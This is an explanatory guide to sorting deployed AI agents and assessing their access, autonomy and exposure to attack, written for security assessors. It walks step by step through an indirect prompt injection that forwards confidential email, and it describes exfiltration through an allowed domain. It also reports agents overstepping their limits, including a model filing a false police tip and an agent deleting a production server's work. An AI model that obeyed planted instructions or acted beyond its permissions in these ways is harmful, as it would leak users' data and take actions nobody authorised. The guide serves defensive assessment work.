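# Categories of deployed AI agent and how to assess their risks

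## What an AI agent is and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. For example, an agent can look up a customer's order, issue a refund and email the customer, whereas a chatbot only explains how to get the refund. Companies now sell agents that browse the web, write software, process invoices and manage a person's inbox. Anyone who deploys one in an organisation has to judge what harm it could do there.

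Researchers disagree on what separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applied four tests instead of choosing a definition. A product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls unaided), change its surroundings through tools it selects itself, and handle loosely worded tasks. The ability to change its surroundings matters most for risk because it lets an agent do harm directly, whereas a chatbot, as Staufer and colleagues point out, often does harm only when a person acts on its output.

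### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. The model cannot open a mailbox or move a file on its own. The software around it supplies the text and turns the output into actions. Engineers call this software the harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. An assessor will usually want to look at seven parts.

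| Part | What it is | In an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The program that produces the next step from the text so far | A Claude, GPT or Gemini model |
| Instructions | Text from the developer and the user that sets the goal and the rules | "Draft replies to meeting requests" |
| Tools | Functions the model can call | Search the inbox, create a draft, send |
| Connectors | Links that let the agent read or change data in another service | The link to the user's mail and calendar accounts |
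| Memory | Notes the agent keeps from one session to the next | "Prefers meetings before noon" |
| Permissions | Limits that the software enforces on what the agent may do | May read freely, must ask before sending |
| Triggers | Events that start the agent without a person asking | A new message arrives |

The instruction "Never send anything without asking" is only more text for the model, so it makes an unwanted email less likely but can't rule it out. A permission that blocks the send tool makes the email impossible, whatever the model produces. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction in *How we contain Claude across products*, which says that instructions and training shape what an agent tends to do, while only limits on its environment determine what it is able to do. When a vendor cites a rule, it helps to ask whether the rule is an instruction or a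 permission.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), gave it to an industry consortium about a year later. A company that sets up one MCP server for its service can offer that service to any agent that supports the standard. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July.

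### One pass through the loop

The parts become an agent when they work in a repeating loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating these steps until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the week's emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. The harness combines the request, the developer's instructions, a list of the tools and any notes from memory into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request to search the inbox. The harness checks that the permissions allow a search, runs it, and adds the emails it finds to the end of the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. One email proposes Thursday at ten, so the model might next output a call to check Thursday in the calendar.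 The harness runs that too and adds the result. After a few more rounds, the agent has saved three drafts in the mailbox and tells the user to review them.

From the second round on, the text that determines the agent's next action includes words from the user, the developer, and everyone who wrote to the user that week.

### Four routes to harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Assessors can usefully split external attackers into those who have to fool the model and those who don't.

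A user can misuse an agent, through malice or carelessness. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical case in which a company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

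An outsider can hijack the agent by putting instructions in text that its model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it.

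An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or overstepping. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an internal test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on random web pages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a false tip about it, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The test's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and several other actions, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) they did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Mistakes can do far more damage when an agent has more access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with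 access to a production server that reportedly deleted months of work.

Finally, an attacker can impersonate the agent. Agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens, so anyone who steals one gains the agent's access without having to manipulate the model. Compromising a component the agent uses can have the same result. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker breaks into a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive rights, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs show these changes and approvals as normal activity by a trusted agent.

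An assessor can learn little about one route to harm from evidence about another. A model that ignored every hidden instruction would not prevent harm from a stolen key, and it might still have filled in that police form.

### How indirect prompt injection works

Hijacking needs a longer explanation than the rest, partly because it has no close equivalent in older software. Prompt injection, in the definition from OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), means placing instructions in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. The indirect form is the one where the attacker has no access to the system at all and only writes something that the agent will later read. Anthropic illustrates it, in a post about its browser agent, with the same email task as above. Step by step, the attack would go like this:

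1. The attacker sends the user what looks like a vendor's inquiry. It also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.
2. The user, who has noticed nothing, asks the agent to draft replies to meeting requests.
3. The agent searches the inbox, and the harness adds the attacker's email to the model's text along with all the others. White lettering hides words from a person, but the model still processes them.
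4. If the attack works, the model's next output is a search for "confidential", followed by calls to forward the results.
5. The harness checks the permissions. This agent may send email, so the messages go out.
6. The agent returns to the meeting requests, and the user gets the drafts as expected.

The attacker needed only an email address. Real systems have failed in a similar way. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files.

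David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that programmers can eliminate a similar attack on databases. An attacker could once type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database could never run the contents as a command. The equivalent fix for an AI agent would be to make it treat emails as information and only the user's words as instructions. David C argues that language models offer no way to make this separation, because inside the model there is only a sequence of text and a prediction of what comes next.

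Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in labels that identify it as coming from the user, the developer or a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. But when the researchers ran it on text whose style and label disagreed, its output matched the style. This suggests that the model internally represents a command on a web page that sounds like a user's request much as it represents a real user's request. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak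 data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

A later paper, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), found that a model's internal states carry some information about whether a command is an instruction or a piece of data. The experiments varied the command's role and its formatting independently. A classifier reading the internal states distinguished instructions from data with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance, while a baseline using only formatting scored 0.508. However, the experiments used controlled prompts that were not written to deceive, and a signal that researchers can read from a model does not necessarily determine what the model does next.

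For now, labels, separators and written warnings are good engineering but not a hard security boundary (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Filters that look for suspicious phrases have a similar weakness, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker makes a bad request sound reasonable.

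### The confused deputy and least privilege

The problem in step 5 is an example of what computer security has long called a "confused deputy", a program with many rights that a person with few rights gets to act for them. The attacker in the email example cannot open the user's mailbox, so they get the agent to open it for them. The insider with the firewall logs did the same thing if they had no right to delete the logs themselves.

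The standard fix in ordinary programs is to check who is making a request and apply that person's rights instead of the program's own. This is hard with an agent because each action comes from a text that mixes the user's words with a stranger's, and there is no reliable record of whose words prompted it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason. Connectors add to the difficulty. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a single deployment can spread authorisation questions across several systems and organisations.

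If the confusion is likely to persist, it makes sense to limit what a confused agent can do. David C cites a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, users wouldn't let a stranger send email from their account, so an agent that reads email from strangers shouldn't be able to send it either.

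This is a strict version of a much older principle, least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat it as critical for agents, and their examples of breaking it are mundane ones, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Applied to the email task, the principle costs almost nothing. Drafting replies takes permission to read the inbox, read the calendar and save a draft. It doesn't take permission to send. Without the send tool, the attacker's instruction may fool the model completely and the forwarding still fails. (The attacker might get something planted in a draft, but then the user has a chance to catch it.)

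Other tasks require every ability that creates the risk. An agent that answers customers while the staff are asleep must both read strangers' messages and send replies. The remaining option is to narrow each permission as far as the job allows, for example by letting the agent reply only to the address that wrote in. Such limits also work regardless of what causes the problem. Anthropic observes that if a password never enters the environment where the agent runs, no careless user, overeager model or outside attacker can get it out through the agent.

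### Why the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The model strongly influences the likelihood, but the damage depends mostly on what surrounds the model, which varies widely across Anthropic's own products.

In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's own machine and can reach files, the command line and the network. Claude Cowork, made for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine (an isolated, simulated computer) that can access a folder the user has chosen. If Claude mistakenly deleted everything within reach, a claude.ai user would lose some scratch files, a Cowork user would lose the chosen folder, and a Claude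 Code user with the protections off could lose most of the files on their machine.

The risks also depend on who uses the agent and where it runs. A programmer asked to approve a command can usually read it, but an office worker would have to guess what it does, so an approval step that protects the programmer may not protect the office worker. An agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data from the same agent on a personal phone.

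Better models do not necessarily reduce the total risk. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected a year earlier. Failures had become less likely, so the company accepted that each one could do more damage. Users make the same trade on a smaller scale whenever they add a connector. Claude Cowork is confined to one folder until a user links it to a mailbox, after which strangers can send it text by email.

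## Sorting deployed agents into categories

If adding one connector can change what an agent can do, no category will describe an agent completely. Sorting is still a sensible first step, because an assessor who knows that an agent works by clicking through web pages also knows which failures to look for first and which attack tests are relevant. Choosing a scheme is hard because there are so many. *agent-risk* (2026), which sets out a method for assessing changes to agents, draws on 85 papers and reports and codes 23 existing taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks. Researchers make these schemes for different purposes, and one made for comparing products or studying a market helps an assessor only with the differences it captures.

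### How the AI Agent Index chose and sorted its products

The AI Agent Index is a good place to start because Staufer and colleagues published their selection rules and recorded 45 kinds of information about each product. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, checked the list against other agent directories, and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. They then applied three sets of criteria to the candidates.

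A product had to pass all four agency tests described earlier. Autonomy is how far an agent's design lets it act without its user's involvement, and a product needed at least L2 on a scale from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. To count as changing its surroundings, a product needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its own tools.

An agent also needed at least one of these signs of real-world impact: about 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of four lists, such as the member list of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

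Finally, the product had to be practical to study, meaning open to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose. Thirty products met all the requirements.

The practical criteria exclude many agents that an assessor is likely to meet, including any that a company built for its own use and any made for one profession, such as law. They also exclude GitHub Copilot, which Staufer and colleagues regard as a narrow coding tool. Claude Code is included, although Anthropic advertises it for coding, because it can do general tasks using code. Cursor and Devin, two other coding products, were candidates but are not on the final list.

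Staufer and colleagues then sorted the 30 products by how users mainly operate them.

| Category in the Index | Products | Examples | How the agents usually act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with agentic tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Manus, Claude Code | Varies widely, from web search to file edits and terminal commands |
| Browser-based agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | Clicking, typing and navigating on web pages or a device's screen |
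| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce | Connectors to business systems, often to update customer records |

An assessor can easily see how people operate an agent and learn something about its risk from that. A chat agent typically finishes a set of actions and waits for the next message, whereas an enterprise agent may start when a database changes. But the interface is a poor guide to access, meaning the data an agent can read and the systems it can change. Claude Code counts as a chat application because its user types requests into a terminal window, and ChatGPT Agent is in the same category. Yet Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, while ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI.

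Even the AI Agent Index does not apply its own categories consistently. Its website labels a product called Browser Use as an enterprise agent, but the paper counts it among the browser agents when discussing autonomy. Both labels are reasonable, since the first reflects who buys the product and the second reflects how it works. The index's *Browser Use* entry lists companies as the customers and quotes the developer's description of the product as an "AI browser agent".

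The Index describes the market as of 31 December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date. It has separate entries for ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and Atlas, one of the five browser-based agents. *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew Atlas after about ten months. According to *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App* (Chris, 2026), OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into a Chrome extension and a new desktop app that combines ChatGPT, a work assistant, Codex and a web browser.

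Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test how the agents behave. For platforms that let customers build agents, they recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so a company's own agent on the same platform may be able to do much less than the one recorded.

### Schemes that sort by something else

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, wanted to help organisations rate the risk of agents they had built themselves. They distinguished agents along four axes: the work an agent does, its autonomy, the environment it operates in, and what it has the authority and reach to change. From these they arrived at seven types:

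- autonomous agents, which pursue goals with minimal human intervention
- coding assistants
- decision support systems, which inform a person's decision
- physical agents
- knowledge assistants, which find and summarise information
- tool-using agents
- transaction agents, which buy, sell or pay

Physical agents, such as robots and driverless cars, raise questions of mechanical safety that are outside the scope here.

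The ARC types separate an agent that can spend money from one that only answers questions, which the Index's categories do not. However, the types overlap. Claude Code is one of ARC's example coding assistants, but it also calls tools, and with automatic approval switched on it can carry out many steps without asking, so it arguably fits three of the seven types. None of the four axes directly covers exposure, which is how easily an outsider can get text or images into the model's input. For example, a knowledge assistant that searches a company handbook and one that searches the open web would get the same label.

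Systems of the same ARC type can also carry very different risks. Coding assistants range from tools that complete a line of code, which Liu and colleagues expect to need the lightest controls, to agents connected to live production systems, which they expect to need the strictest. Similarly, they raise a knowledge assistant's rating from medium to high once it remembers users between sessions and handles regulated data. They advise assessing the specific system rather than inferring its risk from its type.

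In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) sorted 50 agents into ten workload categories so that people could compare tools meant for similar work. They scored each agent on benchmark performance, adoption, public sentiment and the health of the project behind it. They did not assess risk, but one of their distinctions is useful for doing so. They separate coding tools that suggest edits to individual files from software engineering agents that read a whole code base, plan a change, make it and test it. This matters for risk because a programmer sees each suggested edit before it takes effect, but may see only the finished result of a software engineering agent's work.

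Most of the other workload labels are less reliable. OpenAI's Deep Research appears under "enterprise" and Google's Gemini Deep Research under "research", although both search the web and write reports. ChatGPT appears under "consumer" and Claude under "data". The registry also includes entries that are not deployed agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The most misleading entry may be OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant. Gao and colleagues list it as a browser agent and wrongly give Anthropic as its provider. An assessor who trusted that label would concentrate on malicious web pages and could overlook the owner's messages and accounts.

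Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied what companies promise when they market products as AI agents. They collected 102 products from directories and web searches and sorted the advertised uses into three groups. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, creation means producing things like slide decks and apps, and insight means research, analysis and recommendations. They then watched 31 people try representative tasks on two real agents.

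The orchestration category is useful because it picks out products whose actions have immediate side effects. A wrong booking costs money straight away, whereas a bad slide deck does no harm until someone presents it. The insight category is far too broad to be as useful. Shome and colleagues counted 98 products that advertised information retrieval, and their examples of recommendation products include Netflix and Spotify's AI DJ. Advertising is also weak evidence of what an agent has permission to do. A research agent sold only for its reports might have access to a company's private files while it reads pages written by strangers, which makes a data leak possible. The study concerned ordinary users, so it left out developer tools such as Cursor.

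A company can also sort its agents by whether they automate work or help a worker do it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace agents, separates automated deployments from augmented ones, in which a worker uses the agent's output. The risks of the automated deployments fell mainly on the institution, and included legal exposure, operational failure and damage to its reputation. In augmented deployments, the worker bore most of the risk, because their skills could fade and the agent could displace their professional judgement. The category depends on how a company uses an agent, so a product label can't show it, and it is worth recording separately.

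### Five questions for sorting an agent

The schemes conflict mostly because each puts a different property first. An assessor can avoid much of this conflict by asking about the properties directly before choosing a label. Five questions cover most of what the labels above leave out.

1. What starts it? It may be a person's request, a schedule, or a trigger such as a new email. Someone who has just made a request is more likely to be there when something goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues found six platforms whose agents could start on an event and finish without any human involvement.

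2. Where does it act? An agent may work in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what its actions can affect), on web pages, in the files and command line of a real computer, or in a company's records. The answer should describe where its actions take effect, which may not be where the user types.

3. Whose credentials does it hold? An agent might use an employee's own login, a shared service account, or no login at all. Standard lists of AI risks may not prompt anyone to check. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, does not treat the governance of identities as a main area of risk.

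4. Whose text does it read? The answer should include everyone who can get words in front of the model, including the authors of web pages, attachments and shared documents. "Our customers" is often the same as "anyone", because anybody can fill in a contact form.

5. Who can stop it? Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. For four others, including HubSpot Breeze and n8n, they found none, although the agents run on their own. On some enterprise platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so the employee who notices a problem may have to find an administrator first.

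The table gives typical answers for five categories. An individual product may well differ, in which case the assessor should record the actual answer.

| Category | What starts it | Where it acts | Whose credentials | Whose text it reads | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | A user's message | A chat, connected services, perhaps a hosted computer | The user's, through connectors | The user, search results, connected files | The user |
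| Browser agent | A user's request | Web pages or a computer's screen | The user's, on any site where they have logged in | Anyone who can write on a page it visits | The user, if the product allows it |
| Coding agent | A developer's request | Files and the command line | The developer's, including keys stored on the machine | Authors of code, documentation and bug reports | The developer |
| Business-process agent | An event or a schedule | A company's internal systems | A service account or an employee's account | Customers, suppliers and staff | Often an administrator |
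| Always-on personal agent | A message, an event or a schedule | One person's messages, files and accounts | The owner's, often for many services | Anyone who can contact the owner | The owner, if they notice |

An assessor can usually categorize an agent by what starts it and where it acts. The answers about credentials, text and stopping are most useful when they don't match the category's row, because they show where the usual assumptions about that category would mislead. If an agent fits two rows, an inventory can list it under one, but the assessor should check for the typical failures of both.

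The Index has no separate category for coding agents or for always-on personal agents. Coding agents need their own category because their access differs so much from that of other chat products. Liu and colleagues also give them a separate extended assessment, because these agents are part of the software supply chain, produce output that computers execute, and have direct access to systems. A mistake in code can spread further than a mistake in a report, because it can reach every customer who installs the program. Coding tools are also too common to leave out. Gao and colleagues put 18 of their 50 agents in a software development group.

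Always-on personal agents need their own category because they combine risks that usually occur in different products. Like business-process agents, they can start without a request, but they use one person's private accounts and may have no administrator to notice a problem. They are also recent. Staufer and colleagues mention the attention OpenClaw attracted in 2026, after the cutoff for their Index.

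### Products that fit several categories

ChatGPT Agent is a chat product with a browser mode. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry labels it "Chat", and it resembles a general assistant in that a user starts it with a message and can pause or stop it at any time. But it acts in a virtual browser and reads the pages it opens, so an assessor should treat this mode as a browser agent. The hosted computer reduces the damage it could do to the user's files but does not protect accounts the user has logged into through the virtual browser. Ordinary web search in ChatGPT belongs with the general assistants because it mainly retrieves and summarises pages.

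Browser Use is a browser agent when an employee asks it to fill in a form on a website, even if the employer pays for it. If a company's software starts it every time an order arrives, it is also a business-process agent. The assessor should then look for both malicious web pages and errors that repeat across hundreds of orders before anyone notices.

Coding agents used for office work are harder to place. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* that OpenAI had repositioned Codex from a developer tool to a productivity platform for companies, as more non-developers used it. Suppose a clerk asks such an agent to rename a folder of invoices and add up the totals. The agent still edits files and runs commands, so it should stay in the coding category. But two of the other answers have changed, because the text now comes from suppliers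 instead of programmers, and the clerk is a weaker check than a programmer at the approval step (where the agent must wait for consent). A company that approved the agent for its engineers has not yet assessed this use.

With agent builders such as Copilot Studio, the category applies to the finished agent. An employee may choose each tool and trigger by hand, then leave the agent running for months without looking at it. Staufer and colleagues rate the setup at L1 to L2 and the deployed agents often at L3 to L5. Two agents from the same builder can also belong to different categories, for example if one answers staff questions in a chat window and the other updates customer records whenever an email comes in.

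The new ChatGPT app combines several of these problems in one product. *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports and reactions from its launch. One report describes ChatGPT Work as an agent with Codex built in that uses information from a person's apps, works on a schedule, and can operate their computer in the background. The technology writer Federico Viticci complained that it had become hard to tell apart ordinary chats, work agents with connectors, and coding sessions with access to local files. This confusion also matters for safety. Staufer and colleagues warn that when one chat interface covers everything from answering questions to acting on websites, users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

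For a product like this, it is best to list the modes and answer the five questions for each one. The ordinary chat is a general assistant, the Codex mode is a coding agent, and the browser is a browser agent if the model can operate it. ChatGPT Work may need more than one entry, because a task that a person starts and watches is very different from one that reads their mailbox every morning before they wake up. The second is close to an always-on personal agent. Sorting by mode also lets a company approve part of a product. For example, it might allow the chat for everyone and Codex for engineers, but switch off scheduled tasks.

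Modes can be assessed separately only if they are separate in practice. If the software can switch from chatting to operating a browser without the user choosing that mode, the assessor should treat the two modes as one agent with the access of both. Shared memory and connectors cause a similar problem, since an instruction hidden in a web page could end up in a note that another mode reads later. The Index lists OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT Agent with memory disabled among the product's safety measures. An assessor should check whether memory is still disabled in the version their organisation uses.

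## Recording an agent's access, autonomy and exposure to attack

An assessor can infer an agent's typical access, autonomy and exposure to attack from its category, but must then find and record the actual ones. Suppose a company runs an agent that opens supplier invoices in a shared mailbox, checks them against purchase orders, and prepares payments for a clerk to release. That description includes few details of the agent's access, autonomy and exposure, so the assessor has to look for them in the agent's permission settings, its logs, and the list of people who can write to the mailbox.

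### Access: start from the credentials

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, advises agent developers to treat the model as an untrusted component. An assessor can do the same by asking what the agent could do if its model produced the worst possible output, and counting a limit on the agent only if software enforces it.

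Recording an agent's access means listing every account, key and connector it has, checking the permission settings for each, and sorting what they allow under four verbs.

- Read: the invoice agent needs invoices, but its login may open the whole mailbox, including a colleague's question about payroll.
- Change: this covers records, files and settings, and also the permissions of other accounts.
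- Spend: the agent cannot release a payment. If it can edit a supplier's bank details, though, it can redirect the next payment that the clerk releases, and the entry should mention this.
- Send: email is the obvious case, but a file upload or a request to a web page also carries data out.

The assessor should next record the identity behind each permission, including the account's name, who else uses it, and when its key expires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams also have to check on whose behalf it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. They also warn about systems that check an agent's rights only at startup, because an attacker can exploit a permission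 that should have lapsed. The assessor should therefore also record when the system checks these rights.

Finally, the assessor records whether someone can undo each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would still take about four irreversible actions. The average may be a poor guide to any particular agent, since nearly half the calls came from software engineering and Claude did the classifying. An undo function only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days but the company reviews the agent's work every quarter, many deletions will become permanent before anyone checks them.

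### Autonomy: five roles for the user

The AI Agent Index takes its L1 to L5 scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates the levels with a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, the tools and the computer the same at every level.

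- L1, the user as operator: the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked, and offers to complete lines of code.
- L2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, the user as consultant: the agent does the work and asks for advice along the way, for example on which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
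- L4, the user as approver: the agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires consent.
- L5, the user as observer: the agent picks its own data, works around obstacles and delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

L3 and L4 are easy to mix up because agents at both levels ask the user questions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while an L4 agent chooses a bulleted summary and asks the user to approve it.

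Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out (they use "intention" loosely for software). An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. An agent that has dozens of tools but consults its user before using any of them has high agency and low autonomy. An assessor records most of what they call agency in the access entries. Separating the two helps when choosing a remedy, because removing a tool reduces agency and adding an approval step reduces autonomy.

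They also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. This seems right, and it means that an agent's level can't be inferred from a high benchmark score. However, their proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then helps more in each round until the agent reaches a target score. An agent that reaches the target alone counts as L5. An unreliable agent would tend to get a lower level because it needs more help, even if its owner lets it run unattended, and that is the kind of agent someone assessing risk would most want to know about.

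A more direct method is to check which actions make the software wait for a person. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring autonomy by inspecting the code that runs the agent, which avoids the cost and danger of running it. Feng and colleagues accept this as a first step but point out that code does not show how the agent and its user interact in practice, so the assessor should also watch some real tasks. The assessor should also record on the form whether the "user" is a person, because Feng and colleagues' definition allows it to be another AI agent. An L4 agent whose approver is another agent may have no human check.

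The autonomy level also doesn't measure risk. Feng and colleagues judge that an L5 agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so.

### Designed autonomy and granted autonomy

Users can change how much autonomy an agent has after it is deployed. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured this in Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

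Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases rather than jumping at each one, which suggests that capability alone was not responsible and gives some support to Feng and colleagues' view.

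In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported newer figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading them. Still, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, and Anthropic suspects that many people approve individual prompts by reflex. If so, these users are formally approvers but act more like observers.

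The same article announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would run by default in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user. If a company wrote "user approves each action" in July, that record could have been false by September unless the company had locked in the old setting. The change gave the agent more autonomy but may well have made it safer, because in Anthropic's tests the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than people did.

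An assessor should therefore record two levels. The designed level comes from the product's current settings, and the granted level comes from what users do with it, as shown by session logs, approval rates and saved permissions. If these logs don't exist, the assessor should record the granted level as unknown.

### Exposure: whose text reaches the model

Exposure takes some detective work. The method is to take each kind of text that the harness passes to the model and trace it back to the people who can write it. The usual channels are these:

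- emails, chat messages and calendar invitations
- web pages and search results
- attachments and shared documents
- fields in business records, such as a customer's name or the reference on an invoice
- code comments, documentation, bug reports and software packages
- images, including screenshots
- the descriptions and results of tools
- notes in the agent's memory, and messages from other agents

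People tend to miss business records as a possible route for attack. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that entered through a sales enquiry form. Tool descriptions are also easy to miss because they look like part of the software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

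For each channel, the assessor records who can write to it, whether they need an account, whether a person sees the text before it reaches the model, and whether the text starts the agent. If an agent runs whenever an email arrives, an attacker can choose when it runs instead of waiting for a user to ask for something.

One way to check the list is to send a harmless but unusual phrase through each channel from an outside account, then search the agent's logs for it. If the phrase appears in the model's input, the channel is open, but a missing phrase may only mean that the agent hasn't read that item yet.

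The form also needs a list of the ways data can get out, which may be harder to complete. An agent without an email tool can often still request a web page, and an attacker can make it put stolen data in the page's address. Lists of approved sites give less protection than they appear to. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic only to certain domains, but these included Anthropic's own service, and researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account there.

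### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known tests combine these entries. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read the private data and send it out. This kind of theft requires all three, so removing any one prevents it, as removing the send tool did in the earlier email example.

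Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in 2026, takes this approach by limiting the network requests that could carry data out. Malicious instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

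- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

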